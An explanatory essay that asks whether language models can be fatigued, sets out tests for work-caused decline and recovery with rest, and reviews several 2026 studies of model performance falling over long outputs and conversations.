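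Fruit flies doing the same task can apparently show either habituation or fatigue, depending on how quickly the stimulus repeats. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* describes flies that jumped at a smell until repetition stopped them. The experimenters then shook some of the flies for 75 seconds and presented the smell again. When the smells had come at least a minute apart, the shaken flies jumped more than flies that had only waited, as expected of habituation. When the smells had come faster, shaking restored jumping no more than waiting did, which suggests fatigue.

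### Three views of what is enough

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether a machine could be fatigued, because they use the word for different purposes.

Some would say that any decline through use is enough to count as fatigue. The word is already used this way for metal, and the definition used by Britain's workplace safety regulator also supports this view. Behrens, Gube and colleagues (2022), in *Fatigue and Human Performance*, define the fatigue caused by a task as a decrease in performance, an increased perception of fatigue, or both, so in people a decrease alone would count. This view makes testing easy, and a test for decline may be enough for someone who only wants to know when a system becomes unreliable.

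Many things decline with use. Knives become blunt, printers run out of ink, and observers learn that signals are rare and stop reporting doubtful ones. If all of these count as fatigue, we can't tell from the word whether to wait, repair the thing or leave it alone. Engineers can speak of metal fatigue without confusion because they know that a cracked axle will not heal, but most people who hear that a computer program is fatigued will assume that it needs rest.

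On a stricter view, a machine counts as fatigued if its performance declines with work and recovers with rest. Physiologists treat muscles this way, without having to settle what a muscle feels. But this view also includes some unlikely cases, such as a laptop that slows down when its processor overheats and speeds up again once it has cooled.

Others hold that fatigue is a feeling, so performance alone cannot show whether it is present. In 2016 Enoka and Duchateau defined fatigue as a disabling symptom that people report themselves. Research on long mental work gives this view some support, because reported fatigue and reluctance are more consistent signs than falling scores. The students who sat the long SAT tests felt worse and worse while their scores did not fall, and it would be odd to say they were not tired. People also give a tired colleague a rest partly because fatigue is unpleasant,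 and an error rate does not measure that.

If this view is right, no performance curve could show that a machine was fatigued, however closely it resembled a human one. Asking the machine would not help much either. Language models learn from human text, which includes many complaints about being tired, so a model can produce such a complaint whether or not it feels anything.

Behrens and colleagues raise two objections to Enoka and Duchateau's definition. The first is that it relies on self-report both to assess fatigue and to measure one of its two components, how quickly the feeling of fatigue grows. The second is that it overlooks cases where performance falls without the feeling. For example, the drivers who had five hours in bed each night slowed down without reporting a clear change in sleepiness.

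The working definition of mental fatigue is closest to the pattern view because it includes mental work as the cause and rest as the remedy. Readers who think fatigue must be felt can still use the list below to check whether a machine's decline resembles that of tired people, but they would not conclude from a match that the machine was tired.

### A graded list

A machine would have to show two of the signatures because they correspond to the cause and the remedy in the definition of mental fatigue. A decline that lacks either one is not mental fatigue. The other four are supporting evidence. Each makes fatigue a more likely explanation, but its absence does not rule fatigue out, either because tired people do not always show it or because the test for it can easily fail.

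| Signature | Finding in people | Test for a machine | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Required:** decline caused by the work done, with difficulty and material held equal | Over six hours, hard tasks shifted people's choices towards smaller, earlier rewards, but easy tasks did not | Put equal items in random order, and compare demanding work with easy work of the same length | Later items are harder, or the session is simply longer |
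| **Required:** recovery through rest, with the material kept | Men who took ten-minute breaks kept detecting signals, while others declined | Pause, leave everything in the session unchanged, then continue | A lasting change, such as learning or damage, or a build-up of material |
| **Supporting:** recovery that grows with rest | After five short nights, people did better the longer the recovery night | Pause for several different lengths of time after the same work | Any interruption would have helped |
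| **Supporting:** transfer | A 32-minute memory task made people worse at pointing | Switch to a different task | Habituation to one kind of item, or boredom with it |
| **Supporting:** rising variability and lapses | Arai's times for single problems began to scatter well before her average levelled off | Repeat some items, and include some very easy ones | An even shift in caution or strategy |
| **Supporting:** partial rescue by incentive | A larger reward after two hours raised performance without a rest | Give the same encouragement early in some sessions and late in others | A complete loss of the ability or of the information needed |

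Work is hard to control as a cause of decline in a language model, because the model does about the same amount of calculation for every word, whether the word belongs to a hard proof or a shopping list. An experimenter should therefore vary what the items demand. One session could contain 300 problems that each take several steps of reasoning, and another 300 problems of the same length whose answers only need copying. Similarly, both groups in the Paris experiments spent the same long day in the laboratory. The items must also be in random order, so that each comes early in some sessions and late in others.

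The condition that the material stays in place is based on human rest. A radiologist who returns from a break still knows what she is looking for and can recall the morning's cases. A break that helped her only by making her forget them would be a different kind of remedy. A machine's equivalent of her break is time in which it receives no new work and nobody alters what it has stored.

A recovery curve is easier to measure in a machine than in a person. An experimenter can save a session, copy it, and pause each copy for a different length of time, such as a minute or a day, with one copy not paused at all. The copies all start in exactly the same state, whereas sleep researchers have to compare different people.

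In a test of transfer, the best second task makes demands similar to the first task's but uses new material, such as arithmetic in a table of accounts after arithmetic in word problems. If the two tasks are too alike, a decline could be habituation, since *Learning in Plants* lists spread to similar stimuli as a characteristic of habituation. If they have nothing in common, fatigue might not spread, as Helton and Russell's idea of separate resources implies. The large replications of ego depletion found almost no transfer after short tasks, which is a good reason not to require transfer.

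Most language models choose each word partly at random, so their answers to a repeated item differ even when nothing has changed. Variability would therefore count as a sign of fatigue only if the answers varied more than at the start of the session. Very easy items are useful for detecting lapses, because a lapse spoils an easy item as readily as a hard one, while greater caution or a small loss of ability should hardly affect easy items.

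The incentive test is the weakest of the four. A model does not receive money, so the nearest equivalent is to tell it that the remaining items are especially important. This also reminds the model of its task, which it may have received many pages earlier, and a reminder could raise accuracy without any change in effort. A fair test needs a control in which the experimenter only repeats the original instructions.

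The human evidence on incentives is also mixed. Hopstaken's participants recovered when the reward rose, but Gergelyfi's did not. Behrens and colleagues describe one proposal that mental fatigue serves to steer people towards more rewarding or less effortful activities, and another that it serves to prompt them to stop before they come to harm. A better reward should easily overcome the first kind of fatigue, but it might overcome the second only up to a point.

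Lupiáñez and colleagues interpret studies in which motivation and interest reduced the decline as evidence for the role of motivation rather than depleted capacity. On that reading, a rescue shows that the person had become less willing, which still counts as fatigue under the working definition. A reward can also lose its effect. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* applies the habituation list to rewards and predicts that responding for a repeated reward will decline within a session. An experimenter who offers the same reward throughout could therefore mistake the reward's weakening effect for fatigue.

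The list leaves out sleep and the daily rhythm. Both affect people strongly, but neither is part of the definition. Requiring them would exclude machines without any experiment, simply because they are not animals.

### Trying the list on known cases

The list should also work for people, but it fails in one respect because tired people do not always perform worse. The SAT students, like anyone else who keeps up their performance while tired, would not pass the first required test. The list can therefore help decide whether a decline comes from fatigue, but steady performance cannot prove that fatigue is absent.

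Comparison with rested workers reveals some of these cases, as it did in Steinborn and Huestegge's experiment with sums. Experimenters testing machines should also compare groups with and without the pause, instead of relying on a fall from the starting score.

A decline caused by learning does not recover with rest, because an observer who has learned how rare signals are still knows it afterward. A decline caused by boredom may recover, since any break is a change, but it should not transfer to a new task, because the change of task should relieve the boredom.

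The slime moulds show why the two required signatures are not enough to identify fatigue. Their avoidance of the repellent weakened as they repeatedly crossed identical bridges, and it returned after two days without the repellent and with no other intervention. This pattern meets both requirements, but the lack of transfer and the direction of the change show that it was not fatigue. The slime moulds had lost an unhelpful reaction and reached their food sooner.

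An overheating laptop shows several of these signatures. Heavy calculation slows it down, and longer pauses restore more of its speed. Every program on it slows, so the effect transfers between tasks. Encouragement makes no difference to it. The muscle definition therefore gives some reason to call the laptop fatigued, and people who find that absurd probably think that fatigue has to be felt.

### A model that answers 400 items

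Suppose a language model answers 400 equally difficult items in one session, and its accuracy falls from 90% on the first 100 to 78% on the last 100. This decline would look much like a human watchkeeper's.

The experimenter should first repeat the session. If the model's true accuracy had not changed, chance would still produce a gap of 12 points in roughly one session out of 50. Smaller gaps are far less reliable, since with 100 items in each condition, a gap of four points is less than its standard error of nearly six. Running twenty sessions of each kind, with the items in a new random order each time, would cut that error to a little over one point.

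The experimenter then saves the session and tries four probes, each followed by 100 new items. The table gives the accuracy predicted by each of three explanations. The first is that the model does worse when its context contains a lot of text, whatever that text is. The second is that its own earlier answers, some of them wrong, mislead it on similar items. The third is fatigue that builds up within a session. For the new task, accuracy in a fresh session is also 90%.

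| What the experimenter does | Too much text | Misleading earlier answers | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the model continues | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Waits an hour and keeps the text | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| Starts a fresh session | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Starts a fresh session with equal-length filler in place of the earlier work | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| Keeps the text and gives a new task | 78% | 90% | 82% |

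Waiting an hour is the only probe in the table that tests the effect of rest. If accuracy rises to 86%, the model has regained 8 of the 12 points it lost, so R in the recovery formula is 0.67. If accuracy stays at 78%, R is zero and the decline lacks a required signature of fatigue.

All three explanations predict that accuracy will jump back to 90% in a fresh session, so this result supports none of them and isn't evidence that the model needed a rest. But if the model scores 90% in a fresh session on the items that originally came last, those items were no harder than the first ones.

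**Filler.** The experimenter replaces the earlier items and answers with the same amount of other text, such as chapters of a novel. If accuracy is 78% straight away, the amount of text caused the decline, since the model has not answered anything yet. If it is 90%, the decline depends on something about the items or the answers. A second filler, made of the original items with correct answers already written in, would help to show which. If the model does well after correct answers and badly after its own, its earlier mistakes are misleading it.

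**A new task.** A poor score on an unrelated task would look like transfer, but the table shows that a large amount of text would have the same effect. The experimenter therefore also has to give the new task after filler as long as the earlier work. There is a sign of fatigue only if the score is lower after the work than after the filler. If the machine does as well on the new task as it would in a fresh session, the decline is specific to the old items.

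For most language models, an experimenter can predict the result of waiting an hour without running the probe. A model writes its answer in a loop:

1. It takes in the whole context, from the first instruction to the latest word.
2. It combines the context with its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, and calculates a probability for each possible next word.
3. A program picks a word according to these probabilities and adds it to the context.
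4. The loop starts again with the longer context.

In a language model, only the context carries over from one word to the next. Many systems store intermediate results to save time, but these are computed from the same context and weights. Both are unchanged after an hour, so the model assigns the same probabilities as before, and its accuracy will still be 78%, apart from chance variation.

A model may perform differently after an hour's pause if its conditions have changed. The company that runs it may replace it with a new version, shorten the stored text, or insert the current time. The experimenter should use a fixed version and record exactly what text goes into the model before and after the pause.

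The recovery test excludes workers whose condition does not change while they are idle. A model of this kind can never pass it, but other machines can, as the laptop shows, so the list is not unfair to machines in general. People would not call a man tired either if rest or sleep had never made any difference to his work.

### Why deleting text is not a rest

Another version of the objection is that deleting the earlier text, rather than letting time pass, may be the right kind of rest for a language model, because deletion restores accuracy and an idle hour does not.

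Deleting a model's earlier text changes the task as well as the model. A person who comes back from lunch has the same case in front of her and remembers the morning's evidence, but a model that loses its earlier text can no longer retrieve item 12 or apply a rule it worked out at item 150. If a clerk finds the right form faster after a colleague clears his desk, it is probably because the desk was cluttered, which a nap would not have fixed.

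Deletion also works at once, and its effect depends on which text is removed and how much. Rest takes time, and in people longer rest generally restores more, up to a point. The experimenter can test the effect of the amount deleted by removing a quarter, half or all of the earlier text. If accuracy rose steadily with the amount removed, that would show the effect of deletion but would not measure the value of rest.

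The strongest evidence against fatigue would come from producing the decline without the work. The experimenter copies the complete text of the 400 items and answers into a fresh session. The model in this session has answered nothing, but it will also score about 78% because it receives exactly the same context as the model that did the work. The decline depends on the text, whoever wrote it, whereas a rested person does not become tired by being handed finished worksheets.

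Wiehler and colleagues propose that hard mental work causes glutamate to build up in part of the brain. If rest clears this by-product from a person, deleting text might do something similar for a model. But the text is the record of the task, and the model needs some of it. As far as anyone knows, a person who clears excess glutamate overnight does not lose the previous day's work.

Some designs would allow something closer to rest. A system might use its idle time to condense its earlier text, dropping repetition and keeping the facts and rules it needed. If its accuracy then recovered, recovered more after longer idle periods, and it could still answer questions about item 12, it would pass the recovery test with most of the material kept. A system that kept adjusting its weights while it worked could also get worse during work and improve during a pause. The experimenter would have to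 run the probe to find out how an hour's wait affected either system.

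## Published claims of fatigue in language models

In 2026, two pairs of papers applied the word "fatigue" to language models, one using a "Fatigue Index" and the other a "fatigue capacity". Both pairs measure how a model's output gets worse as its answer grows longer, and neither tests the effect of rest.

### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, define cognitive fatigue as a gradual loss of coherence, calibration and reliability while a model writes a long text. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They want to warn users while the model is still writing, so they calculate the index as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). The index combines three signals:

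1. For each new token, the model gives a weight, called attention, to every earlier token. The first signal is the attention on the opening 64 tokens of the prompt.
2. The model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. The second signal, drift, is the distance between the current list and the one at the end of the prompt.
3. The third signal is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when one next token is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely.

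The formula is:

FI = 0.40 × (1 − A) + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

A is the attention signal, D is drift as a share of a fixed maximum, and E measures how far entropy falls outside the range the researchers treat as healthy, 3.8 to 5.0. All three run from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights by judgement and set the alert level at 0.50.

An answer can pass that level without going wrong. For example, if the attention signal is 0.05, drift is at its maximum and entropy is a healthy 4.2, the index is 0.38 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.63.

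Most of the tests used OPT-2.7B, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters. It wrote 27,405 answers of up to 120 tokens (about 90 English words) to questions from three collections. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens, when a person writing an answer would have done almost no work, and then more slowly towards about 0.94.

Over whole answers, the index had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.86 with the amount of repetition, depending on the collection, though the paper's abstract gives 0.94. Over the first 20 tokens the correlation was only about 0.4, so the index tracks repetition much better than it predicts it early.

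Repetition serves here as the outside check that Muscio wanted for fatigue tests, but it is only partly independent of the index. As Marwah and colleagues acknowledge, repetitive text tends to have low entropy, and entropy is part of the index. When they compared very repetitive answers with the rest, the index ranked the very repetitive answer higher about 98% of the time. Entropy alone did so 95% of the time and attention alone 31%, which is worse than guessing. They still give attention the largest weight because they consider it the most direct sign of whether a model is following its instructions.

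The researchers also compared nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Average entropy ranged from about 0.3 to 3.6, so all nine fell below the healthy band. The lowest average came from Llama-2-13B-Chat, which produced grammatical stock refusals. They call this "safety fatigue", but the model may simply have learned to refuse.

Two of their results suggest that the index responds more to text than to work. In one test, they kept the question and evidence the same and varied the amount of neutral filler in the prompt. When the prompt was 1,446 tokens long, the attention signal, which has the largest weight in the index, was near zero from the first words of the answer to the last, so it was already at its worst before the model had done any work.

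The index also followed almost the same curve for all three collections, with averages between 0.81 and 0.83. Marwah and colleagues conclude that the decline does not depend on the type of question. But a decline caused by work should be steeper for more demanding questions, and they did not compare easy and hard questions of the same length.

The researchers call "fatigue" "an intentional analogy chosen for interpretability" and warn that taking it literally could mislead users. They mainly claim that the index detects repetitive text.

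### A "pause" that adds work

*Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier demonstration by an overlapping team, displays the index while a model writes and offers four remedies. One, called PAUSE, inserts a one-line check every 30 tokens to bring the model back to its task. The model keeps working during the check and has more text in its context afterwards, so PAUSE is closer to a reminder than to a rest.

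Two other remedies rebuild the context from the original prompt and the most recent text, either at fixed intervals or when attention to the prompt falls too low. Both delete the text in between, which is also different from rest. The fourth adjusts how randomly the model picks its next token, to keep entropy near a target.

The researchers report results for one question put to one model, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The average index was 0.36 without any remedy and 0.31 with PAUSE. Adjusting the randomness, without any interruption, also lowered it to 0.31. That remedy acts directly on entropy, which makes up 35% of the index, so it could lower the index without improving the answer. The results table includes no measure of whether the answer was correct.

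The healthy range for entropy was 1.5 to 3.0 in the demonstration and 3.8 to 5.0 in the later paper. Falcon-7B-Instruct averaged about 3.4 in the later tests, which is above the first range and below the second. The two setups differ, and the researchers warn against comparing values across settings, so a given value of the index cannot by itself identify a fatigued model.

### Fatigue capacity

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) uses a task closer to the laboratory work of Arai or Bills. The model receives a text of random words and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. It has to copy out the text with every replacement made, and a program checks the result. Because the words are in random order, the late ones are no harder than the early ones.

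Kutomanov sent GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 2,958 requests to replace words in texts of 20 to 10,240 words. In total, 642,430 words needed replacing. Accuracy held steady at the beginning of an answer and then fell. Once it began to fall, each doubling of a word's position in the answer divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 14. At that rate, a model that was right 99% of the time at word 1,000 would be right 87% of the time at word 2,000 and 32% of the time at word 4,000.

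The "fatigue capacity", calculated from this decline, is the number of words a model can get through before its success falls to a chosen level. A separate "instruction capacity" is the number of rules it can handle.

Longer texts also lowered accuracy at the start of the answer, when the model had replaced hardly any words. For texts above roughly 270 words, each doubling in length divided the odds of success by about five. This part of the loss comes from the size of the task rather than from work already done.

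Far into an answer, however, accuracy depended on the word's position and hardly at all on the total length of the text. Of all the results in these papers, this one most resembles an effect of time on task. Kutomanov suggests, without having tested it, that the rules become harder to apply as the distance from them grows. But the rules come before the text, so when the text is long they are already far away when the answer begins. If distance were the whole explanation, total length should also matter late in the answer.

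Another possible explanation is the scoring. In 995 of the requests, about a third, the model lost its place by skipping, merging or adding lines, or by stopping too soon. Kutomanov counted every replacement after that point as wrong, so one slip could produce hundreds of errors late in an answer.

In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) separates a model's errors into three kinds: losing its place, applying a rule wrongly, and changing a word that no rule covers. This resembles the division of a watchkeeper's errors into lapses, misses and false alarms.

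The second paper compares seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA. They could handle between 10 and 36 rules at the chosen level of success, but ranking them by fatigue capacity gave a different order. A model that handles many rules may still lose accuracy over a long answer.

The size of a fatigue capacity depends heavily on the method of calculation. At a 95% success level, one version of the capacity for GPT-4o mini was either 5,071 words or 1.9 words, depending on how many rules Kutomanov assumed when estimating how much requests vary in difficulty. He therefore moved the level to 50%, where this assumption no longer matters. But few people would accept work that is half wrong, and some of the new capacities are longer than any text he tested.

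Neither paper shows that work causes the decline. Kutomanov varied the share of words that needed replacing, which changes the demands of the task without changing its length, and accuracy was much lower when the share was high. But the statistical model in the first paper assigns a high share the same penalty at every position in the answer, so it shows that texts with many replacements are harder, not that they make performance decline faster.

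An experimenter could separate the effect of doing the work from the effect of the text already being there by giving the model the first half of the answer already written, as in the example of the 400 items.

### Results that look like recovery

Studies of how well models follow instructions contain a pattern that looks more like human recovery. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and tested 11 models. The simulated users asked everyday questions and set conditions on the form or style of the answers, such as a length limit. When a user set one condition at the start, compliance fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last.

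In some conversations, a new condition replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Compliance returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, then often fell faster than it had the first time. On a graph, this would look much like the performance of a watchkeeper who recovers during each break and tires sooner after it.

However, the models had no break, and the only change was a new instruction. If 40 turns of work had fatigued a model, it should also have done worse on the condition it received at turn 41. The return of compliance after a change is closer to habituation than to fatigue.

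The recovery may occur simply because the new instruction is close to the end of the context. Kutomanov describes a study of conversations about images in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points. The faster decline after a replacement could come from a conflict between the current condition and the cancelled ones, which remain in the text, but Canaverde and colleagues did not test this.

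Two features of their method affect the size of the decline. When a conversation became too long for a model, they dropped its earliest part, which could include the only statement of the condition. They also used another model to judge compliance, and in a check it wrongly rejected 11.5% of the answers that met the condition. Kutomanov points out that this error rate is about as large as the decline of "more than 11%" they report for a single condition, although the average across the models was 26%. A judge that became less reliable as conversations went on could produce a decline, but it would not explain why compliance returned to its first level at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41.

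A fresh session can also restore correct answers. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, checked that a model could answer a factual question phrased in two ways. A simulated user then contradicted the model, insisted on a false answer and finally cited an authority. When the model first accepted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it in several ways.

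The researchers analysed 126 such events. When asked the questions again with the whole conversation in the context, the models answered 68 correctly. In a fresh session they answered 114 correctly, a net gain of 46. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, accounted for 35 of the 46, and it was the only model whose gain remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A fresh session did not help larger models run through an outside provider, which answered 75 of 87 questions correctly in a fresh session and 79 with the conversation kept in place.

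These errors came from a few misleading messages and not from long work. The experiment is still useful because the researchers could change one part of the conversation at a time. They repeated the test on the 46 events from Llama 3.2 3B with stricter controls:

| Earlier text in the context | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, including the pressure | 16 |
| The question and the model's original correct answer | 32 |
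| The question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| None (a fresh session) | 41 |

The model did about as well with a short neutral history as with none, so the errors depended on what the earlier text contained. This matches the "misleading earlier answers" explanation in the 400-item example.

Another of their tests came closer to giving the model a rest while keeping the earlier material in context. After milder disagreement, the same model answered 24 of 47 questions correctly when asked immediately in the original wording. It answered 33 correctly after five neutral exchanges and 39 in a fresh session. The improvement after the neutral exchanges looks like partial recovery, because the false claim was still in the context. But each exchange added text and moved the false claim further from the end of the context, whereas leaving the model idle for the same length of time would have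 left the context unchanged.

Dutta and colleagues also tried asking a model the question again in fresh sessions whenever it changed its answer, and keeping the answer only if two wordings of the question gave the same one. Persistent false answers fell from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user's correction was right, correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh sessions did not include the correction or any other earlier text.

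Telling a model to start again has a weaker effect than removing the misleading text from its context. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, added an instruction to reset after a user had pressed for a wrong answer. In two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B, the instruction only partly offset the user's text, and the probability of the wrong answer remained 25 to 66 percentage points higher than in a clean context.

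### The claims against the list

The table compares the four main studies with the six signatures that a machine's decline should show. "Not shown" means that a study's relevant results do not establish the signature, and "not tested" means that the study has no relevant results.

| Signature | Marwah and colleagues: Fatigue Index | Kutomanov: fatigue capacity | Canaverde and colleagues: replaced instructions | Dutta and colleagues: fresh session |
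|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Required:** decline caused by work | Not shown; filler alone affects the index | Not shown; items are equal, but work and text grow together | Not shown; a new instruction removes the decline | Not tested; pressure causes the errors |
| **Required:** recovery through rest, with the material kept | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Supporting:** recovery that grows with rest | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
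| **Supporting:** transfer | Not tested | Not tested | Not shown; a new instruction starts at the first-turn level | Not tested |
| **Supporting:** rising variability and lapses | Not shown; text becomes more repetitive | Shown, if losing the place counts as a lapse | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Supporting:** partial rescue by incentive | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The only entry marked "shown" needs a qualification. Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini's risk of losing its place at each line grew as the answer went on. People's lapses also become more frequent with time on task. But a person on watch who misses one signal can still catch the next, whereas a model that has lost its place may copy the wrong lines from then on.

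People and models also differ in variability. Tired people become more irregular, as Arai's and Chiwa's times show, whereas the models that Marwah and colleagues tested tended towards the same few phrases, with low entropy. A model stuck in a loop has become more regular, nearly the opposite of the human pattern.

### Newer models and long agent runs

These studies mostly tested small or inexpensive models. None used the strongest models of 2026 or followed an agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) through hours of work. Kutomanov reviews several studies that come closer. In one, Mistral Large 3 had to follow rules of behaviour as an agent. It obeyed 73% of the prohibitions at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, but it carried out the required actions every time. General fatigue would probably affect compliance with both kinds of rule.

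In another study, models had to switch between unfinished programming tasks. Their average success rate on the tasks of interest was 11.5 percentage points lower than when they did not have to switch. The loss varied widely between models. GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 49% to 43%, while Kimi K3's fell from 48% to 34.5%. The models had text about other tasks in their context, so the study does not test for transfer.

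A third study tested more than 50 models on single long answers that a program could check. Answers were more accurate at the beginning than at the end. When 15% of the earlier part of an answer was wrong, only about half of what followed was right. This supports the explanation that a model's own mistakes mislead it.

Kutomanov reviews research that traces errors on long inputs to several causes, including the position of the needed information, interference from similar earlier items, and the number of instructions that apply at once.

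The pattern of errors over long work can also resemble lapses. Kutomanov describes a study of long sequences of document edits in which about 80% of the loss in quality came from rare but severe failures. An average over the whole sequence would make this look like a gradual decline. As with the 400 items, leaving a copy of the session idle would help show whether such failures were signs of fatigue.
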